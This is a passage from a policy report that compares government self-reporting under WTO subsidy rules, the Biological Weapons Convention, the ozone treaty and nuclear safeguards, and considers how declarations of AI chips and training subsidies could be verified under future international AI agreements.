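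Vessel tracking has gaps, because a crew can switch off the transponder and most small boats don't carry one. Even a perfect track would show only where a ship had been, not who paid for its fuel. If a regional body blacklists the *Vladivostok 2000*, Russia is barred from subsidising it for as long as it stays listed. To check whether Russia is complying, another member would need a list of the vessels that receive Russian subsidies.

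The names and identification numbers of vessels are therefore the most useful of the optional items. An official in another country needs them to look up each subsidised boat in the tracking data and on the blacklists, and see where it fished and whether anyone had caught it breaking the rules. Even a full list would not show how much each vessel received, because that isn't among the items listed in Article 8.

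## Self-reporting in arms control and environmental treaties

Treaties on weapons and pollution rely on governments to report on themselves, as the WTO's subsidy rules do, but they differ in who checks the reports and what happens when a government doesn't submit one. If governments report badly under all of them, the problem is probably self-reporting itself, but if some of the treaties get good reports, more of the problem lies in the WTO's design.

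### Biological weapons reports, which nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 members but, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, no organisation to carry it out (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The Implementation Support Unit helps members with administration, and in 2022 they agreed to enlarge its staff from three to four.

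Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have exchanged yearly reports known as confidence-building measures. The topics include high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The convention's text does not mention these reports. Members agreed on them at a conference in 1986 and in 1991 added a form for governments with nothing to declare, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

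| Year due | Reports received | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025, by 12 September | 108 | 57% |

The 2023 figure comes from CBW Events, which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, and the others come from the support unit. The 2024 total was a record. The 2025 total probably ended higher still, because about 25 of the previous year's reports arrived after mid-August. Reports are due on 15 April, and only 67 arrived on time in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

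In *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), Daniel Feakes, the head of the unit, calls the reports the convention's only formal tool for transparency. In August 2025, Feakes told members that the reports were no substitute for verification and were not designed for judging compliance, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, but no inspectors visit the laboratories listed in the reports.

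The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 while running a huge secret biological weapons programme, so a count of filings would have recorded it as a government that reported. Other governments learned about the programme from defectors rather than from the Soviet filings, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Members began negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. CBW Events notes that the talks could have continued if they had not required consensus.

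Few governments regularly read one another's reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 national officials responsible for the convention. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever did. About 65 per cent of the reports for 2025 were open only to other members, so outside scientists could not compare them with published research. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists restricted access among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, little analysis and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

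Even so, more governments file these unread and unchecked reports than file subsidy notifications. The gap remains when EU states, which file separately under the BWC, are excluded. Even if all 27 of them filed in 2024, 54 per cent of the other BWC members did too. On the same basis, 33 per cent of WTO members outside the EU had filed subsidy notifications for 2025 after sixteen months.

The officials who write the BWC reports describe much the same obstacles as trade officials. They lack staff, time and technical knowledge, and many have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. Yet the number of members that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The unit has held 55 training events since 2022, with participants from 145 member states, and in 2024 it opened a new website for filing reports. Training may have worked better here than at the WTO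 because the first report is the hardest and later ones can repeat much of it. But the pandemic also drew attention to dangerous pathogens during these years, and nobody has separated the pandemic's effect from the training's.

### Ozone reports, which nearly every government files

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A 2016 amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of those chemicals but warm the climate. Each of the treaty's 198 parties must report how much of each substance it produced, imported and exported each year, within nine months of the end of that year.

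| Year covered | Parties | Filed on time | Filed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 197 | 190 (96%) | 197 |
| 2020 | 198 | 181 (91%) | 198 |
| 2022 | 198 | 175 (88%) | 198 |
| 2023 | 198 | 163 (82%) | 198 |
| 2024 | 198 | 170 (86%) | 197 |

These counts come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Parties have been less punctual since 2017, but every party has eventually reported for every year from 1986 to 2023.

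Nearly all of the 93 WTO members that had not filed subsidy notifications for 2025 by October 2026 also belong to the Montreal Protocol. As of August 2026, only one party to the Protocol, Armenia, had yet to report its ozone data for 2024. These governments can evidently produce a yearly report under the right conditions, which is strong evidence against general administrative weakness as the explanation for the missing subsidy notifications.

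One of those conditions is that the reporting question is narrower. An ozone official adds up tonnes of listed chemicals, taking many of the figures from import licences, and doesn't have to make the judgments that subsidy reporting can require, such as whether a subsidy is "specific" or what a bank would have charged for a loan. The Secretariat also asks parties about blank cells in their forms. Eight parties left cells blank in their reports for 2024, and after the Secretariat asked, all eight either confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent different forms.

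The parties also address each failure to report individually. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8* names the four parties that had not reported for 2024: Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties declared these four in non-compliance until their data arrived and referred them to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that handles breaches. Three of the four had filed by the following August.

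An earlier list shrank in the same way. At its 74th meeting, the committee had at least seven parties to discuss over missing data, including Mali and North Korea, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only Côte d'Ivoire remained on the Secretariat's agenda for the next meeting. The chair of the SCM Committee also read out names, with little effect, but each government was one of dozens on the list.

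The committee also depends on political agreement. The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 because they had not agreed on its members for that year, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2026).

Developing countries also have a financial reason to report. The Multilateral Fund, financed by richer parties, helps them switch to other chemicals and supports the national ozone offices that compile the data. Early reports help the fund's managers plan this assistance. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The WTO can invite officials to workshops on subsidy notifications, but it does not pay for the offices that prepare them.

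Linking money to data can reward exaggeration. A country's limit on HFCs is calculated from the consumption it reports for certain baseline years, so a government can raise its limit by exaggerating those figures. By August 2026, four parties had asked to revise their baselines. The requests may all be honest corrections, but a government's interest in the result is a reason to check them.

The treaty also bans parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which encouraged governments to join. Parties that break its rules can lose rights under it, including trading rights. But the committee normally starts with explanations, assistance and a plan for returning to compliance, so a government that has merely fallen behind risks little by admitting it.

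### What the ozone reports missed

The Secretariat can compare some reports with one another. For 2024, 52 parties reported exports and named the destination for 99 per cent of them by weight. The Secretariat then sent totals to the 161 destination countries, whose officials could compare them with their own import records. But smuggled cylinders may not appear in either country's figures.

A check on paper also cannot establish which of two figures from the same government is right. The Secretariat looked into eight possible breaches, carried over from the previous year, of the limits for 2024. Five governments corrected their data, and the new figures put them all within their limits. Uganda's HFC figure, in tonnes adjusted for warming effect, fell from 94,318 to 35,728. Eritrea's figure went from 17 tonnes above its limit to 4 tonnes below it. The governments may simply have made arithmetical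 mistakes, but the corrections were also self-reported.

The most serious known failure involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Parties were to end almost all production for such uses by 2010, and their reports showed production close to zero. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012.

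They could work this out because CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate:

emissions = amount that breaks down − fall in the total amount in the air

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and 2 per cent breaks down each year. Without new emissions, the total would fall by 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 45,000 tonnes, then 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. If the yearly fall later slows to 32,000 tonnes, emissions have risen to about 68,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation can also affect the readings, so the scientists used several models to allow for them.

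Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions alone did not prove that anyone had broken the treaty. But leaks should decline as the stock of old foam shrinks, and the scientists could find no plausible way for old foam to cause such a rise. New, unreported production was the most likely cause. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas.

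In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That growth accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the source of the rest, because many parts of the world had no station close enough.

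China tightened enforcement, and measurements published in 2021 showed that emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Outside measurement therefore worked, but slowly, since six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. The episode also shows that thousands of tonnes of production can go unreported even when every country files its report. The Chinese government may not have known about the illegal plants, in which case its report could have been honest but wrong.

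Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release when they make a common refrigerant. Measured emissions exceed reported ones. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked their scientific panels to analyse the gap in 2025. A year later they asked for more work and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. Even governments that submit nearly all their required reports can hesitate to pay for or host the equipment that would test their figures.

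### Nuclear declarations, which inspectors check

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it, then reports changes to the stock.

The agency checks these declarations partly by accounting. It divides a country's nuclear industry into areas and draws up a balance for each:

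material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If the measured closing stock is 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether this matters depends on how precisely the plant can measure. A loss of 3 kg needs an explanation if the typical error for the whole balance is 1 kg. If the typical error is 4 kg, measurement error could account for that loss, or even for a loss of 8 kg, the amount the IAEA assumes might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors therefore also weigh containers, take samples for laboratories to analyse, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

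This system was much better at verifying what a state declared than at finding what it left out. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since the treaty came into force, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors far wider powers. Iraq at first denied having one.

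In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying large magnets away from a military site. The magnets belonged to machines for enriching uranium, and in July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to buildings inspectors had visited for years. On 18 July the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

Iraq had accounted correctly for the nuclear material it declared, but its declarations left out much of what was in the country. The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections at undeclared sites, but in practice it had concentrated on declared ones. It lacked the information and political backing to search a country for undeclared sites.

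The IAEA had become more suspicious by the time North Korea declared, in 1992, that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's checks had exposed a false declaration within about a year, but the agency could not make the government correct it.

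The agency's main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model for an extra agreement with each state. It requires states to declare not just nuclear material but also related activities and facilities, such as uranium mines, enrichment research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already at the site. They can swab surfaces for microscopic particles that show what kind of material people have handled there.

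This gives the agency more ways to find a contradiction. If a state declares no enrichment but has a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, it needs to explain why. The agency also compares declarations with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. It still cannot rule out a small, well-hidden plant.

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but the NPT does not require it. Iran signed one in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2021. A state can therefore stop accepting the strongest checks while remaining in the treaty, although doing so warns other states.

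About half the states with full IAEA safeguards agreements have little or no nuclear material and qualify for a simpler arrangement that suspends most routine reporting and inspection. The IAEA tightened this arrangement after 2005, so these states must now send an initial report and accept inspections if asked. The WTO has no simpler arrangement for members without subsidies.

### The four systems compared

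| | WTO subsidies | Biological weapons | Ozone | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What governments report | Specific subsidies, their amounts and trade effects | Laboratories, defence research, outbreaks and vaccine factories | Production and trade of listed chemicals | Nuclear material and plants; related activities under the Additional Protocol |
| Who checks | Other members, if they choose | Nobody | Secretariat and committee check the data; scientists measure the air | IAEA inspectors |
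| Physical trace | Little beyond company accounts and budgets | Little that reveals the purpose of the work | Gases in the air | Material, particles and large plants |
| What filing brings | Little beyond better knowledge of one's own policies | Some reassurance for other members | Help from the Multilateral Fund for developing countries; good standing | Access to nuclear trade and reassurance for other states |
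| What silence costs | Reminders and questions; no automatic penalty | Reminders | A finding of non-compliance, review by a committee and possible loss of treaty rights | Demands for access, a finding of non-compliance and possible referral to the Security Council |
| Filing rate | 44% after 16 months (2025 round) | 60% (2024) | 86% on time; over 99% within a year (data for 2024) | No comparable rate; the IAEA publishes conclusions about states instead |

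The ozone record shows that self-reporting can produce nearly complete filing. The WTO's poor rate must therefore be partly due to its own arrangements, including a difficult form, little reward for filing and no body that deals with each missing report. The table suggests that incomplete reports have a different cause. China submitted its ozone data and Iraq its nuclear declarations, but both left things out. Outsiders found the omissions because China's gas had spread through the air and Iraq's machinery had to be kept somewhere. Better incentives to file would not have revealed either omission.

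A physical trace is of little use unless somebody has the means and authority to look for it. Iraq's magnets were just as large before 1991, but nobody with both was looking for them. Scientists could monitor compliance with the ozone treaty by sampling air in Korea without China's permission, whereas nuclear inspectors usually need permission from the state they suspect.

### Limits of the comparison

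Four systems are too few to show which feature matters most. The ozone treaty has clearer questions, paid staff and a committee that names late parties, and it got all of these early. Any one of them might account for most of its success. All 51 parties ineligible for help from the Multilateral Fund have filed for 2024, so the fund's money cannot be the whole explanation. But most of these parties are richer countries that tend to report reliably anyway.

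Governments that belong to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, must report their imports and exports every year, and no inspectors check the figures. By late August 2026, three months after the deadline, 61 per cent of the 115 governments due to report had done so (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*), which is close to the BWC's rate. Treaties without checks can evidently do better than the WTO, though neither of these two comes near the ozone treaty.

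The stakes also differ. A false nuclear declaration can lead to sanctions or war, so governments will pay for inspectors and tolerate intrusions that they would reject for subsidies. A government may also care more about hiding a weapon than a subsidy, so the IAEA probably faces more determined concealment than the SCM Committee does. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of how well inspectors would do with subsidies.

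States also choose which treaties to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have nuclear weapons. Israel has not signed the BWC, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it. A treaty's figures may therefore leave out the governments with the most to hide. Such gaps cannot explain the ozone treaty's record, since nearly every country takes part. But governments agreed to that treaty when few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were already being developed.

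The WTO has the opposite problem, because governments joined it for access to foreign markets and had to accept the duty to report subsidies to get that access. Some would probably never have signed a separate treaty on subsidy reporting, and such a treaty might have had a higher filing rate without them.

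## What the record implies for AI agreements

An AI agreement could ask governments to declare two things. One is compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The other is training support, such as grants, cheap loans, equity, subsidised electricity or free computing time. Chips can be counted and, like ozone-depleting gases and plutonium, they leave traces outside government files. Training support is mostly money, and declaring it would be much like notifying a subsidy.

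Governments have not yet agreed to declare either. Researchers have worked out how declarations of compute might operate, while governments have focused on what AI companies should disclose.

### What states would declare about compute

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical treaty with an especially demanding duty to report. Each state would give an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip it had. It would do the same for the machines that make the chips, and keep the list up to date. The checks would aim to rule out large numbers of chips at undeclared locations, without trying to account for every chip.

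*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how inspectors could visit declared data centres to check that their total computing power stayed below an agreed limit. Inspectors could also visit chip factories, or stay at a site permanently. The paper gives New START as a precedent, a nuclear treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, mainly to count particular weapons.

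Companies own many chips, and a government can declare only those it knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that large providers of computing power report the locations of their data centres to their own governments, which would verify the reports through inspections or other means. Getting this information from companies may be easier than getting subsidy figures from other ministries, because a government can pass a law requiring companies to provide it.

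The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft would make reporting of chip clusters mandatory, as a first step towards moving the chips into fewer places. The reports would be checked against supply-chain records, electricity data and satellite images.

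All these proposals combine declarations with verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines as checking whether a claim is true. The WTO's subsidy rules provide for declarations but not verification.

Inspectors would have to check what a state declared and also look for what it left out, and these tasks need different methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a cluster of chips has been doing, which others could compare with the work its owner declared. It does not cover undeclared chips. Inspectors can have a good method for checking declarations and still miss what a state leaves out, as happened in Iraq, which passed inspections of its declared nuclear material for years.

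According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposals for international control of compute also depend on tools that are not yet ready for such use, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Simpler checks may come sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look at methods the US could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these methods for American export controls, but think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

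### What governments have asked companies to disclose

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would be open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. States would not have to declare their chips or spending.

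The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, also makes developers responsible for most of the disclosure. They promise to reveal their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, which have no equivalent in the WTO's subsidy rules. Whistleblowers could supply information that a company doesn't control.

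The promises on reporting between governments are much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds verification to that list but sets up no procedure for it. The French group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

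A reporting system for AI already exists, but it is voluntary and collects reports from companies and other organisations. The OECD runs this system, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Participants describe how they follow the 11 actions in a G7 code of conduct, which cover matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD publishes the answers in full and does not verify them.

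The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler form and said more than 50 organisations had pledged to fill it in (OECD, 2026). It asked for reports by 1 September to be included in its next review. At the end of November its website listed 35 new reports.

A comparison of the two lists shows that only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that had pledged a report had one on the site. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. Anthropic had filed a report although it was not on the list of pledges. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again.

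Three months after the target date, a little over a third of the companies that had volunteered to report had done so. More may follow, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, and a company's public pledge is a much weaker commitment than a treaty. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that companies that promise to report will do so.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much advanced AI they cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in 2026, but so did the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. None of the 60 reports from the two rounds came from a Chinese organisation.

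### Checking a declared number of chips

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and they know how many they sell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in its draft that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites public databases of chip owners and large data centres compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

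Suppose a state declares 800,000 AI chips, but sales records imply that it has bought 1 million, give or take 10 per cent. The true number is probably between 900,000 and 1.1 million, so the declaration is 100,000 chips below even the low end of that range. If the state had declared 920,000, the records would have given no reason to doubt it.

A shortfall does not prove that the state lied. The state might reply that 60,000 of the chips have worn out and that its companies installed another 90,000 in data centres abroad. If both claims are true, the calculation changes as follows.

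| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Worn out | −60,000 | −60,000 | −60,000 |
| Installed abroad | −90,000 | −90,000 | −90,000 |
| Should be in the country | 750,000 | 850,000 | 950,000 |
| Declared | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Unexplained | −50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The declaration is now within the margin of error, but inspectors would still want evidence for both deductions. They could ask for disposal records for the 60,000 and check whether the countries where the 90,000 are supposed to be have declared them, much as the Ozone Secretariat compares one country's exports with another's imports.

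Even if the evidence holds up, as many as 150,000 chips could be missing from the declaration. The check is precise enough if the agreement restricts only projects that need 500,000 chips, but if 50,000 would be enough to break the rules, the agreement needs better sales data or a second method.

Electricity provides one. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts. The 800,000 declared chips would then use 1,200 megawatts, which inspectors could compare with the electricity supplied to the declared sites. The possible 150,000 undeclared chips would need 225 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. The institute's draft points out that large data centres are visible in satellite images, and that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

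These methods have different sources of error. A mistake in a manufacturer's sales records, for example, would not affect a utility's meter readings. Two estimates that agree are therefore stronger evidence than either alone. With subsidies, a second estimate often measures something different from the first, so it may add to the confusion.

Compute still presents some problems of definition. A new chip can do the work of several old ones, so states would have to report the types of chip as well as the number. They would also need rules for chips in transit or in storage. Negotiators could settle most of these questions in advance with a list of chip models and a cut-off date. They could not do the same for subsidised loans, because officials have to estimate what interest rate a commercial bank would have charged.

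Late reports would be a bigger problem under an AI agreement than they are at the WTO, where delays of sixteen months are common. If a state's stock of chips grows by half every year, 800,000 chips become about 1.37 million in that time, so even an honest declaration would be badly out of date.

A correct count also does not show how the chips are used. A company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. An agreement that limited training would need checks on how companies used their chips, and these checks are the part of the agreement that would depend most on technology that is not ready.

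### Declaring support for chips and AI training

Governments already have to report some of their support for AI to the WTO, because chips are goods and members must report specific subsidies to chipmakers. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, according to Lee (2025), and Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, puts government chip subsidies worldwide at $380 billion.

Global Trade Alert's database lists measures that another government could look for in the notifications. Its entries include *Launch of the CNY 344 billion National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund III*, about a Chinese state fund, and *Government announces measures to support the local artificial intelligence industry*, about Beijing. *Department of Commerce signs USD 500 million CHIPS award with SandboxAQ* (2026) describes an American award to a company that uses AI to search for new chip materials.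 Global Trade Alert (2026) also records a grant to the German chipmaker Bosch for its American business.

| Programme | Announced amount | Start | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's third national chip fund | $47.5 billion | May 2024 | Equity |
| AI measures in a Beijing development zone | – | March 2024 | Unspecified aid |
| US award to SandboxAQ | $500 million | June 2026 | Equity |
| US award to Bosch | Up to $225 million | July 2026 | Grant |

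The two Chinese programmes began in time for the 2025 round of notifications. If another government cannot find them in China's filing, it can ask why under Article 25.8. The American awards came after that round's deadline, so their absence from the 2025 filing would not indicate a failure to report. Under the two-year practice, they need not appear until June 2027.

China could report the Beijing measures even though they apply to only one development zone. The WTO's database of environmental measures shows that China's 2023 notification included entries for single cities, such as a fund for hydrogen fuel cells in Changshu. But when the WTO's Secretariat reviewed China's trade policy, it found that the country's disclosures were not complete or detailed enough to give a clear picture of its support, according to the Irish Examiner's *WTO cites a 'lack of transparency' on China's industrial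 subsidies*.

The two largest amounts in the table are equity, so they are a poor measure of any subsidy. The $47.5 billion is the fund's registered capital, and Chinese officials could argue that the fund invests like any other shareholder.

Support for training is even harder to find in WTO notifications. The duty to notify covers only subsidies related to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, so a government could probably omit a grant for training such a model without breaking any rule. This is an inference from the scope of the SCM Agreement, and a WTO panel might disagree. If the inference is right, an AI agreement could not simply reuse WTO notifications and would need its own definition of training support.

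Negotiators would then face the same problems as with a cheap loan to a steelmaker, along with some new ones. Suppose a government lets a company use 10,000 of its supercomputer's chips free for 2,000 hours, a total of 20 million chip-hours. Electricity and staff cost the government $1 per chip-hour, and a commercial provider would have charged $3. An official could report the $20 million the government spent or the $60 million the company saved. The official might also report nothing, on the grounds that any company could have applied for the computing time.

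An agreement could avoid part of this argument by having governments report chip-hours rather than their value. Inspectors who already knew how many chips the supercomputer had could check whether the figure was possible. A government could similarly report how many kilowatt-hours it sold at a discount, and leave others to work out what the discount was worth. This would make some support for training countable, but it would not help with loans, equity or tax concessions, and no proposal described here does it.

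### The case against unverified declarations

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, made a similar argument about the WTO in a speech, asking how members that can't meet basic duties to notify can "purport to fix bigger problems" such as overcapacity. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), which quotes the speech, adds that decades of raising the matter in committees have not worked and that it is time for a different approach.

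Applied to AI, the argument has four steps, and only the first two rest on direct evidence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many governments do not send reports that nobody checks and that cost little to omit | Filing rates for WTO subsidies and biological weapons |
| Some governments that do report leave out what others most want to know | China's wind power fund; the Soviet biological weapons programme |
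| Governments would treat unverified AI declarations in the same way | Inference |
| An agreement that relies on the declared figures therefore needs another source for them | Inference |

The third step is weaker for compute than for training support, because a list of chips would be more like an ozone report than a subsidy notification. Arrangements like the ozone treaty's might get most compute declarations submitted on time, but they would do less to make them complete. The comparison with the WTO is close for training support, because the same treasuries and provinces would be reporting the same kinds of loans and grants.

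**Few states matter.** Small, poor countries with hardly any AI chips account for much of the WTO's low filing rate. Most large economies file their subsidy notifications, and an agreement on compute might need only a handful of parties at first. In a group of ten, each missing declaration would also be easy to notice. This answers the first step of the argument well, but not the second.

A small group also depends on the right states joining. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that Britain needs the US and China on board, but neither is among the nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories. The number of states that matter may also grow. In the example above, 90,000 chips were in other countries, and confirming this would require declarations from those countries too. For subsidies, the group is already large, since Global Trade Alert has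 recorded 537 subsidy measures affecting chips in 42 jurisdictions since 2017.

**Declarations give inspectors something to test.** An inspector can compare a government's declared list of sites and chip numbers with what is there, and the government must explain any specific difference. Without a declaration, there is no official figure for an outside estimate of 1 million chips to contradict, and the government can decline to comment. Australia had a similar difficulty with India's sugar buffer stocks.

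This is a good reason to require declarations even from governments that nobody trusts, and also to verify them, since a declaration is useful as a test only if someone checks it. An unverified figure might even do harm, because rivals who believed a false declaration of 800,000 chips might wrongly conclude that they had no need to hurry. If they didn't believe it, they would go on planning as though they had never received it. These are inferences, but they suggest that unchecked declarations would reassure only governments already inclined to trust each other.

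**Higher stakes could change how governments report.** Governments may care much more about each other's AI than about each other's sugar subsidies, and so be willing to pay for inspectors and put pressure on those that don't report. They may also have more to hide. Kim notes that the US has justified its chip subsidies on national security grounds, and Article XXI of the GATT already lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An AI agreement with the same exception would let governments withhold much of the information it was meant to reveal.

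The invented large state from the earlier model gives a rough idea of which effect would be larger. It pays $2 million to prepare a report and has something to hide that others know little about. In the second column of figures, every cost except preparing the report is ten times as high.

| Large state's options (total cost) | Original stakes | Ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything | $32 million | $302 million |
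| Report, but leave out the sensitive item | $3 million | $12 million |
| Send nothing | $10 million | $100 million |

Leaving the item out still does the state by far the least harm, because higher stakes increase the harm from honest reporting along with everything else. Higher stakes should improve filing rates if they increase all the harms together, because sending nothing becomes a worse option than before. But the state would report everything only if other governments became about thirty times as likely to notice the omission, whichever column applies. Sales records and electricity data might make omitted compute that much easier to notice, but it is hard to see what would do the same for a loan from a state bank.

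The stakes also affect who should receive the reports. A government might give an international inspectorate details of its data centres that it would never publish, and the IAEA gets much of its information in confidence. But independent researchers who compile chip databases from public sources would not see confidential declarations, and they might notice a mistake that the inspectors missed.
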